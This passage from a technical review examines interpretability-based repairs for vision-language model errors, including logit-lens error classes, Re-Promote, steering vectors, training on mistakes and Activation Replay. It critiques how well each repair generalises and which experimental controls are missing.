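Zhang divides the errors into three classes, using the model's answer, its default answer and the logit lens. The default is "yes" for LLaVA and "no" for the other two models.

| Class | Definition | LLaVA | Qwen | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-Override | The wrong answer matches the default | 52 false "yes" | 158 false "no" | 84 false "no" |
| Encoded-but-Disconnected | The wrong answer goes against the default, and the truth ranked first at some middle layer | 148 false "no" | 18 false "yes" | 16 false "yes" |
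| Perception Failure | The wrong answer goes against the default, and the truth never ranked first | 0 | 24 false "yes" | 100 false "yes" |

Encoded-but-Disconnected and Prior-Override don't identify separate mechanisms, because the same error can have either name depending on the model. If the middle layers rank "yes" first and the model wrongly outputs "no", the error is called Encoded-but-Disconnected in LLaVA but Prior-Override in Qwen.

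LLaVA's default also looks wrong for these questions. "Yes" and "no" are correct equally often on POPE, yet 148 of LLaVA's 200 errors were false "no" answers. Unless the sample of questions was unbalanced, LLaVA was answering "no" too often. If LLaVA's default were "no", all 148 errors would move to Prior-Override.

The counts also differ between analyses. In the intervention experiments, InternVL3 had 56 Encoded-but-Disconnected errors instead of 16, and 55 Perception Failures instead of 100. Zhang attributes such differences to the layer windows used in each analysis. But Zhang also reports that the truth ranked first in 68.5% of InternVL3's 200 errors, which can't be correct if it never ranked first in 100 of them.

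The counts also conflict with Zhang's statement that the middle layers ranked "no" first in fewer than 5% of false "yes" answers. The statement fits LLaVA, where this happened in about 1 of 52 such answers, but the classes imply 18 of 42 for Qwen, or 24 of 42 in the intervention experiment. Middle layers that lean towards "yes" whatever the picture shows could therefore explain LLaVA's results, but not all of Qwen's.

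### Re-Promote and prompt debiasing

Zhang tested two interventions that need no donor. Re-Promote, which Zhang used on LLaVA, adds the middle-layer scores from the logit lens to the model's final scores:

new logits = final logits + α × W · norm(h(12))

Suppose the final logits are 10 for "yes" and 11 for "no", and layer 12 gives 4 and 2. Adding the layer 12 logits with α = 1 gives totals of 14 and 13, so the answer changes from "no" to "yes". The table shows the share of LLaVA's errors that this method corrected at different values of α.

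| α | Encoded-but-Disconnected (142) | Perception Failure (7) | Prior-Override (51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54.9% | 42.9% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 85.9% | 85.7% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 96.5% | 100% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Much of the 85.9% follows from the definition of the class. Every Encoded-but-Disconnected error in LLaVA is a false "no" for which "yes" ranked first somewhere in the middle layers, and Re-Promote adds scores from one of those layers. The definition doesn't guarantee that "yes" was ahead at layer 12, or by enough to overturn the final answer, but the 100% success rate at α = 2 means that "yes" was ahead of "no" there in all 142 cases. The success rate therefore depends mainly on α. The 0% for Prior-Override is just as predictable, because these errors are false "yes" answers and the middle layers almost never ranked "no" first.

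Re-Promote could therefore be doing little more than pushing answers towards "yes". It also corrected the Perception Failures, even though the correct answer had supposedly never ranked first in those cases. The natural comparison would be with the constant that Bendre and colleagues added to every POPE answer.

Zhang doesn't claim that Re-Promote is ready for use, and states that applying one intervention to the whole benchmark doesn't raise accuracy. Zhang's explanation is that some classes of error can't benefit, but answers that are already wrong can't lower accuracy. Re-Promote corrected 128 of the 200 errors, so accuracy must rise unless the intervention also breaks at least as many correct answers. Re-Promote would, for instance, turn a correct "no" with the same logits as in the example above into a false "yes".

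*Where Hallucinations Live* (Hegde, Liu et al., 2026) proposes a check for interventions on yes/no questions. It measures the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", separately for questions where each answer is correct. An intervention fails if it shrinks the variation within either group by a factor of three or more, or if the averages of the two groups end up no more than 0.5 apart. One of the paper's own edits, disabling attention in the first layer of a model called Liquid, fails badly. It lowered the share of "yes" answers from 78% to 0%, and the model then produced only empty text when asked open questions. The check catches a broken model, but adding a constant to the "yes" logit would pass because it changes neither the variation within each group nor the gap between the averages. Evaluating Re-Promote would therefore also require counting the correct answers it breaks.

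Prompt debiasing adds an instruction that counters the model's default answer. Qwen and InternVL3 were told to look thoroughly and say "yes" when in doubt. This corrected 31 of Qwen's 158 Prior-Override errors (19.6%) and 19 of InternVL3's 89 (21.3%), but almost none of the other errors. Prior-Override contains all of these models' false "no" answers, so telling them to say "yes" more often could hardly correct errors in any other class. The opposite instruction corrected only about 4% of LLaVA's Prior-Override errors.

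Zhang tested both interventions only on answers already known to be wrong. Anyone who knows that a yes/no answer is wrong can correct it by giving the other answer. Zhang also trained a classifier to predict the three classes without access to the correct answers, but trained it only on errors, so it could not distinguish wrong answers from right ones. In Qwen, its accuracy was 68%, lower than the 79% achievable by always choosing the most common class.

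### Encoded but unused colours and materials

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim without using patching. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs, with up to 15 answer options. They estimate that LLaVA had encoded the necessary information in 84.4% of the cases it got wrong, and Qwen in 70.0%.

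Zhang looked for the answer at the last token, but Veikherman and colleagues looked at the image tokens, which can't contain information from the question. If a model called a red traffic light green, for example, they applied the logit lens at each layer to the image tokens inside the traffic light's box and measured the share of other colour words that ranked below "red". A small classifier combined these shares across layers. A second classifier used attention to judge whether the model had located the traffic light. They counted an error as "encoded" only if both classifiers gave a positive result.

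This test is harder to pass by accident than Zhang's, because it uses many options and the classifiers were trained on labelled examples of both right and wrong attributes. On new examples, the combined score separated right attributes from wrong ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound that allows for false positives. They added noise to the object and compared how often the classifiers failed to find the evidence before and after:

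lower bound = 1 − misses on the original errors / misses after adding noise

For LLaVA, the classifiers missed the evidence in 15.6% of the original errors. The reported bound of 77.5% implies that they missed it in about 69% after noise was added, since 1 − 15.6/69.3 = 0.775. The bound for Qwen is 61.0%.

These bounds assume that the classifiers reject cases with no real evidence at least as often as they reject noisy ones. This may not hold, because image tokens that encode "fire engine" could make "red" rank highly even if the model had not encoded the vehicle's colour. Noise hides the fire engine as well as its colour, so the rejection rate on noisy cases may overstate how often the classifiers reject cases like this.

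The information may also become readable too late to affect the answer. In Qwen, evidence about colours and objects rose sharply near the last layers. In Bhutani and colleagues' experiments on related models, the image tokens had little influence on the answer by then. The earlier layers must have contained the information, but perhaps not in a form that the attention heads could use.

To test whether the models could use the evidence better, Veikherman and colleagues increased attention from the question to the object's image tokens. At every layer and head, they multiplied the weight on those tokens by about 7.4, then rescaled all the weights to add up to 1. This corrected 25.2% of errors with detected evidence and 12% of errors without it, but made 4.74% of right answers wrong.

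If these rates applied to LLaVA, which was wrong on 39.2% of questions, the edit would correct about 9 answers in every 100 and make about 3 correct ones wrong. That would be a useful gain, but someone has to mark the object in each photograph first. The edit left three quarters of the errors with detected evidence uncorrected. The difference between 25.2% and 12% supports the classifiers' diagnosis, though errors with detected evidence may be closer to the right answer and so easier to change. Boosting attention to a random region would help distinguish between these explanations.

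### Attacked images with correct captions

Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite combination, a corrupted internal state and a correct answer, in *Corrupted but Correct*. They made small changes to the pixels of 200 photographs to get Qwen2.5-VL-7B to produce the caption "A coconut." The first stage of the attack targeted only the vision encoder, and the second targeted the whole model. The first stage failed on 153 photographs and succeeded on 47. The model mentioned a coconut for 38 of those 47 but not for the other 9.

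Arokiaraj and colleagues argue that the attack corrupts the encoder's output for every image, and that the language backbone then either amplifies or suppresses the coconut signal. Their evidence is the rank of "coconut" under the logit lens, compared with its rank on the clean photographs. At the connector, the rank improved by an average of 5,724 places for the 38 susceptible images and 3,619 for a sample of 50 resistant ones. By the last layer, it was still 3,754 places better for the susceptible images, but 1,580 places worse for the resistant ones.

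The encoder may still treat the two groups differently. The improvement at the connector was more than 50% larger for the susceptible images, and the groups were partly defined by whether the attack on the encoder had worked. The susceptible group contains only images for which the model mentioned a coconut, so a better final rank is to be expected.

Another measurement probably contains an error. After the word "A", "coconut" ranked 3,488th of 152,064 vocabulary entries for all 200 photographs, both before and after the attack. Different photographs should change the rank at least slightly, so the image probably did not reach the model during this measurement. Arokiaraj and colleagues instead interpret the fixed rank as a constant of the model's architecture that the attack can't change.

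They describe their evidence as correlational and write that their software could not perform activation patching on this model. But Zhang and Lietzow and colleagues both patched the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The clean version of each photograph would be a well-matched donor. For a resistant image, an experimenter could copy the attention and MLP outputs of layers 15 to 18, where the suppression seems to begin, from the clean run into the attacked one. If those layers actively suppress the coconut, its rank should improve.

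## Whether repairs hold beyond the cases they were tuned on

Zhang tested Re-Promote only on known errors. Researchers who used broader tests usually found smaller gains, and sometimes new errors. In the most thorough of these tests, a model trained on its own mistakes corrected 83% of similar mistakes on new images. On questions chosen without regard to its mistakes, its accuracy rose by only 5 percentage points, and it got worse at one type of question.

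### Distances from the tuning data

Suppose a researcher tunes a repair on rendered kitchen scenes, with questions such as "Is the cup to the left of the plate?" The test cases can be more or less similar to these.

| Distance | Example |
|---|---|
| New examples of the same template | The same question about other rendered kitchens |
| New objects and scenes | "Is the dog to the left of the car?" about street photographs |
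| New wording or answer format | A choice between two captions instead of yes or no |
| Other benchmarks | A test set whose images, questions and scoring come from other researchers |
| Other models | The same repair in a model from another family |

A repair can do well on another benchmark whose questions resemble the tuning data, yet fail on a smaller change, such as a reworded question. When researchers test a repair on another model, they usually fit a new steering vector, because one fitted to the first model generally isn't meaningful in the second. Success then shows that the fitting procedure transfers, but not that the original vector does.

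Two more tests are useful at every distance. The repaired model should do as well as before on tasks that the repair wasn't meant to change, and the repair should do better than an equal-sized change at a random location. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* uses the random-location control, although it tests damage instead of repair. On questions about basic features such as colour and position, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 71% with a random tenth of its heads masked, but 13% with the selected tenth masked. Masking more than a quarter of the heads at random also caused a sharp drop, so the control is informative only when the change is fairly small.

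The next table applies these tests to repairs from the earlier experiments.

| Repair | Kind | Furthest test passed | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thube, pasted attention and MLP states | oracle patch | none beyond the patched trials | true statements |
| Bhutani and colleagues, clean image tokens | oracle patch | a second benchmark, with a new donor for each image | answers that were already right |
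| *Arbitration Failure*, steering vector | fixed edit | new images of the same kind | random vectors of equal length |
| Li, Li and colleagues, image-or-memory direction | fixed edit | new kinds of conflict | a test in which nobody chooses the setting |
| Cui, Prakash and colleagues, position directions | fixed edit | every question in a set of photographs, in one of two models | balanced answers on What'sUp |
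| Li, Ye and colleagues, repeated middle-layer outputs | fixed edit | captions and a second benchmark | random layers from the middle of the network |
| Liu, Zhong and colleagues, weakened components | fixed edit | a second benchmark, in most models | a constant subtracted from the "yes" logit |
| Zhang, Re-Promote | fixed edit | none beyond known errors | answers that were already right |
| Basu and colleagues, MultEdit | weight update | reworded questions | other photographs and other buildings |
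| Ma and colleagues, preference training | weight update | ordinary photographs and, in part, new relations | adapters confined to the located layers |

The work on repeated middle-layer outputs and on preference training lacks the control that would show whether patching helped at all. That control is worth running because, in text-only experiments on fact editing, the layers that tracing highlighted were often not the best ones to edit.

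### Training a model on its own mistakes

Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, tested one repair across most of these distances. They started by collecting cases that the model gets wrong, as many patching experiments do, although they did not use patching.

Researchers generated 2.5 million pairs of yes/no questions from the labels of two photograph collections, COCO and GQA. The questions in a pair concern the same image and differ in one detail, so they have opposite answers. For example, one question asks about a white drape and the other about a purple drape. A pair counts as correct only if the model answers both questions correctly. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct failed 22.2% of all pairs and 53.7% of those about spatial relations.

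One author checked 100 of these failures and found that only 45 were clear model errors, while 37 had a wrong stored label and 18 were ambiguous. Wrong labels are overrepresented among failures because a right answer scored against a wrong label counts as a failure. Qi and Wang therefore asked three other AI models to answer each question from the image, and kept a pair only if the majority agreed with both labels.

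They then trained LoRA adapters throughout the language backbone on 12,000 of the remaining pairs. To limit forgetting, they mixed in 12,000 general examples, most of which used the original model's responses as target answers. The next table compares results on held-out failures, which use new images, with results on 747 pairs sampled whether or not the model had failed them. One author labelled the 747 pairs without seeing the stored labels or any model's answers.

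| Type of question | Held-out failures corrected | Pairs sampled regardless of failure: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relation | 93.0% | 66.7% | 96.8% |
| Counting | 90.0% | 98.0% | 98.8% |
| Negation | 88.9% | 88.7% | 79.7% |
| Object presence | 76.3% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| Colour | 66.1% | 88.0% | 90.3% |
| All | 82.8% | 87.4% | 92.4% |

The spatial repair works by this measure, and it also raised accuracy from 70.8% to 97.5% on pairs whose wording pointed to the wrong answer. The negation repair appears to work on the held-out failures but makes performance worse on the other set.

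Testing on held-out failures misses most of the damage from training, because the original model got hardly any of those cases right. On the broader set, training corrected 73.8% of the model's errors and broke 4.9% of its right answers. The original model was wrong on 12.6% of pairs and right on 87.4%, so the corrections raised accuracy by about 9.3 percentage points and the new errors lowered it by about 4.3.

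Accuracy fell mainly on questions that were rare in training. Only 6.1% of the negation pairs used for training were about absent objects (e.g. "Is there no toaster in the image?" for a kitchen without one). Accuracy on such pairs fell from 88.0% to 65.9%, while accuracy on negations about present objects rose from 89.3% to 93.6%. Qi and Wang's analysis suggests that the model learned to respond to negated wording with the answer that would be correct if the object were present.

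The failures also share clues in their wording. A simple classifier given only the questions answered 73.2% of held-out failure pairs correctly. It reached 93.7% on negation but did no better than chance on the broader set. When a black picture replaced the photograph, the trained model still answered 47.5% of the held-out failures correctly, compared with 1.9% before training. A large part of the 82.8% could therefore come from learning the question generator's phrasing.

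The unmodified model corrected some of its own failures when the prompt changed. It passed 10.0% of the held-out pairs under a slightly different instruction and 25.1% after Qi and Wang reworded the questions, although the rewording also changed the incorrect number in counting questions. Any test on preselected errors, including a patching experiment, risks counting unstable answers like these as repairs. The right baseline is the unmodified model, rerun under the exact test conditions.

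### From held-out failures to new tasks

The repaired model did very differently on the tests below, depending on the wording and the task.

| Test | Original model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out failures, original wording | 10.0% | 82.8% |
| Held-out failures, reworded | 25.1% | 75.4% |
| Spatial pairs sampled regardless of failure | 66.7% | 96.8% |
| The same spatial pairs, paraphrased | 62.0% | 87.3% |
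| What'sUp photographs, choice of caption | 97.6% | 97.7% |
| What'sUp, yes/no questions about an object under another | 84.5% | 26.4% |
| Two images, choice of the one that fits a caption | 74.3% | 49.6% |

Most of the spatial gain survived paraphrasing. The collapse on "under" is harder to explain as a loss of vision, because the repaired model chose the right caption for every one of these photographs. When asked yes/no questions, it correctly agreed 99.8% of the time that one object was under the other, but in 70.3% of cases it also agreed that the same object was on top, compared with 11.7% for the original model. Training had changed how the model answered yes/no questions, and the change depended on which words the question used. With "below" and "above" instead of "under" and "on", the repaired model answered correctly for 99.6% of the photographs.

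The drop on two-image questions had another cause. The original model usually described both images before choosing, with a median response of 131 tokens, while the repaired model answered with only "First" or "Second" and often chose the same image for two opposite captions. A model trained on the general examples alone fell about as far, to 48.4%, so the repair data weren't needed to cause the drop. Telling the repaired model to describe the images first recovered 10.7 points on average. Adding two-image examples to the training recovered 12.4, but the gain ranged from 2.6 to 28.9 points across training runs.

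Qi and Wang also chose four benchmarks before testing any trained model on them. The repaired model gained 2.9 points on CV-Bench 2D and lost 3.3 on BLINK, mostly on tasks with two images. It showed no clear change on the other tests. The CV-Bench gain is weak evidence for the spatial repair, because every trained model improved on counting questions, including the one trained only on general examples.

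In a comparison similar to the random-location control, Qi and Wang trained another model on the same number of verified pairs, chosen regardless of whether the original model had failed them. The model trained on the original model's mistakes scored 8.5 points higher on held-out failures and 0.8 points higher on the broader set, with an interval from −0.8 to 2.5. Targeting errors therefore helped mainly on the test made up of such errors. This comparison used only one training run.

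Checking the labels mattered far more. The model trained on unchecked failures still corrected 76.0% of held-out failures, but accuracy on the broader set fell from the original 87.4% to 80.8%, and it answered only 4.0% of negations about absent objects correctly. On each of the five benchmarks that Qi and Wang used while developing the method, it scored within 0.7 points of the model trained on checked data, so those benchmarks did not reveal these problems.

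The evaluation covers only one model, one author supplied all the human labels, and the broader set uses the same question templates as the training data. Still, it is much more demanding than the tests of most repairs found by patching, and a test on held-out failures alone would have missed almost every problem this evaluation found.

### Steering that works only on average

A steering vector can help on average and still have the opposite effect on many individual questions. Suppose it raises the correct answer's logit advantage by 3 on seven questions and lowers it by 2 on three others. The average change is (7 × 3 − 3 × 2) / 10 = +1.5, which hides the three decreases.

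Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured such reversals in text-only models in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. For each of 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as sycophancy, they built a vector by averaging the difference between the model's states at the desired answer and at the opposite one. In several sets, the vector had the reverse of its intended effect on almost half the questions.

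Part of the variation came from the answer format. Although Tan and colleagues had balanced how often the desired answer was "A" or "B", and "Yes" or "No", some vectors still worked much better when the desired answer had a particular label. So even with balanced data, a vector meant to correct invented objects could be better at pushing a model towards "no" than towards "yes".

They also added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts tended to keep working, though usually less well, and some failed. Transfer was better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a difficulty for repairs, which are meant to produce behaviour that the model doesn't normally show.

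A follow-up, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), tested whether different training prompts would help. It compared seven kinds of prompt on 36 of these behaviours in Llama 2 7B. All seven worked on average, and none was clearly best. Steering reduced the desired answer's logit advantage on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Such a reduction doesn't always change the model's answer.

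Braun and colleagues found a useful warning sign. Each training example gives a difference d(i) between two states, and the steering vector s is the average of these differences. Their agreement can be measured as:

agreement = average of [d(i) · s / (length of d(i) × length of s)]

If all the differences point the same way, the agreement is 1. Behaviours with higher agreement were easier to steer and had fewer reversals. Steering also worked better when the states for the two answers were clearly separated along s. Piórczyński and colleagues' failed correction for damaged images is consistent with this, since the damage moved different images' states in nearly unrelated directions. Braun (2026) concludes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that adding one vector is often too simple a change, because many behaviours don't correspond to a single direction.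 Agreement is easy to measure before steering, so researchers could report it for vision-language models too.

These counts come from text-only models, but VLMs have similar problems. Cui, Prakash and colleagues' position edit in Gemma-3-4B broke nearly as many answers as it corrected. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) reports that when existing steering methods reduce hallucinations, they also change how a model writes, and proposes a way to build more selective vectors. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) notes that steering against hallucinations still lacks comprehensive evaluation.

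One response is to adapt the vector to each input. *Learning to Steer* (2025) does this for a multimodal model by training a small network to predict the vector, and reports much better results than existing steering methods, including the use of one average vector. The best layer can also vary by input, so *Where to Steer* (2026), which studies language models, chooses the layer for each input instead of fixing it in advance. If the best layer also varies by input in VLMs, a layer chosen from a patching heat map averaged over hundreds of images could be wrong for many of them.

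Adapting the edit won't help if the model lacks the information. In experiments on factual questions in text-only models, *HACK* (2025) separated errors where the model had the needed information from errors where it didn't. Steering corrected up to 33% of the first kind and very few of the second. A single average over both kinds would hide this difference.

### Spatial repairs found without patching

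Researchers have also improved answers to spatial questions without patching to choose where to intervene. In *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked at attention maps and found that errors often coincided with attention to irrelevant objects. Their method, ADAPTVIS, concentrates the model's attention on fewer parts of the image when the model is confident and spreads it more widely when it is not.

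*GRASP* builds on linear probes, which found correct spatial information inside models that gave wrong answers. It changes states in the middle layers to strengthen that information and adjusts the output scores to reduce the influence of language habits.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Semantics* that the errors arise because image token vectors are so long that they overwhelm the signals marking each token's position. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, image token vectors had lengths of about 10 to 1,000, compared with 0.3 to 1 for text tokens. The researchers rescale the image vectors to match the text.

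Their main evidence is that shuffling the image tokens reduced accuracy only slightly, from 56.6% to 56.3% on CV-Bench 2D and from 61.4% to 58.6% on GQA. But Cui, Prakash and colleagues found that the vision encoder has already encoded positions in the tokens' content, which shuffling doesn't change. The proposed mechanism is also incomplete, because LLaVA's backbone normalises each state before computing attention. An image vector with a large norm therefore doesn't directly produce a high attention score, though it can make each layer's additions small relative to the vector.

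In experiments on PaliGemma 2 and Idefics3, researchers extracted steering vectors for concepts such as spatial relations and counting from a text-only language model, then added them to the VLM's states. They used CV-Bench to choose the layer and steering strength, and 25 to 50 examples from each of the other test sets to choose whether to steer image tokens, text tokens or both.

| Repair | How its designers chose it | Test sets | Reported gain |
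|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, adjusted attention | attention maps | spatial benchmarks, including What'sUp and VSR | up to 50 points |
| *GRASP*, adjusted states and output scores | linear probes | What'sUp, VSR and VSI-Bench | up to 26.1% on images and 9.7% on video |
| Qi and colleagues, rescaled image tokens | token lengths and shuffling | 3,000 questions about synthetic shapes, and standard benchmarks | consistent gains, larger in scenes with more objects |
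| Steering vectors from text | search on CV-Bench | What'sUp and CLEVR, among others | up to 15.8 points on What'sUp and 34.2 on counting in CLEVR |

The largest gains in this table exceed those of the fixed edits for left-right errors, but this is weak evidence about which method is better because the starting accuracies differ. A gain of 50 points requires an original accuracy of 50% or lower. Song and colleagues' role direction started from 82% or more on What'sUp, and Qi and Wang's original model already chose 97.6% of its captions correctly. The maximum gain also doesn't show the typical gain. For the text-derived vectors, the average gain across datasets was 7.6 points with the best way of building them, compared with 1.0 for a prompt asking the model to attend to the concept.

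These results show that patching isn't necessary for a sizeable gain. A researcher could test whether patching provides an advantage by applying a patching-based edit and one of these repairs to the same model, using the same prompts and questions and tuning both with equal effort.

### An earlier version of the model as donor

In *Boosting Reasoning in Large Multimodal Models via Activation Replay*, Xing, Hu and colleagues (2025) use an earlier version of the same model as the donor, run on the same image and text. Unlike the donor in an oracle patch, this donor is available for every question.

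The recipient is a model after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training stage that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The donor is the model before that stage. Xing and colleagues found that this training had changed some image-token states more than others. They sorted the states by the entropy of their logit-lens probabilities:

entropy = −sum of [p(word) × log p(word)] over the vocabulary

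If the lens gives "triangle" almost all the probability at a token, the entropy is low. If many words share the probability, it is high. The low-entropy states had changed more, so Activation Replay moves them back towards their earlier values:

1. The earlier model processes the question, and the method records the logit-lens probabilities at its image tokens.
2. The trained model receives the same input, with a small adjustable vector added to each image token. These vectors start at zero.
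3. Gradient descent changes the vectors so that the trained model's probabilities at low-entropy tokens come closer to the earlier model's.
4. The trained model answers with the adjusted image tokens.

This method changes the input until the internal states become more similar, so it isn't ordinary patching. Xing and colleagues also tried pasting the low-entropy states in directly. The table shows accuracy with both methods on three benchmarks of visual mathematics and logic.

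| Model and benchmark | Earlier model | Trained model | Direct patch | Adjusted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Eureka-7B, MathVerse | 41.1 | 45.1 | 45.1 | 47.7 |
| MM-Eureka-7B, MathVision | 25.5 | 30.6 | 31.6 | 31.5 |
| MM-Eureka-7B, LogicVista | 35.6 | 49.2 | 50.5 | 51.0 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B, MathVerse | 41.1 | 47.0 | 47.5 | 49.2 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B, MathVision | 25.5 | 30.3 | 33.5 | 33.2 |
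| VL-Rethinker-7B, LogicVista | 35.6 | 46.1 | 47.6 | 49.7 |

The donor is less accurate than the recipient on every row, so copying its answers would lower the scores and is unlikely to explain the gains. The choice of states also mattered, since pasting in high-entropy states instead lowered MM-Eureka's MathVerse score from 45.1 to 42.1. This is a useful control, though not quite an equal-sized random change, because the two groups may not contain the same number of states or differ from their donors by the same amount.

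The gains extend to visual search and video. For these tasks, according to the supplement to *Boosting Reasoning in Large Multimodal Models via Activation Replay*, direct patching replaced the adjusted tokens. DeepEyes-7B's score rose from 53.7 to 56.3 on a test of searching high-resolution images. Video-R1-7B's score rose from 36.5 to 40.9 on one video benchmark and by 0.8 to 4.0 points on three others.

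Some of the main reported gains are probably too high. Xing and colleagues tried 12 combinations of entropy threshold and step size on MathVerse, and for three models, the main results match those from the best combination for each. Those gains are 2.2 to 2.6 points, but the average over all 12 combinations is about 1.0 to 1.3 points. The method needs both models in memory, and in one test the gradient step took 4.4 seconds for a question that the trained model normally answered in 12.9 seconds.

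Activation Replay solves the donor problem only for errors that the later training introduced or made worse. If the earlier model also reports chairs in empty rooms, its activations are no better to patch in. The published tests cover mathematics, general knowledge, visual search and video, but not invented objects or confusion of left and right. A researcher could first check whether the earlier model makes fewer of these errors just by running both models on the same questions.
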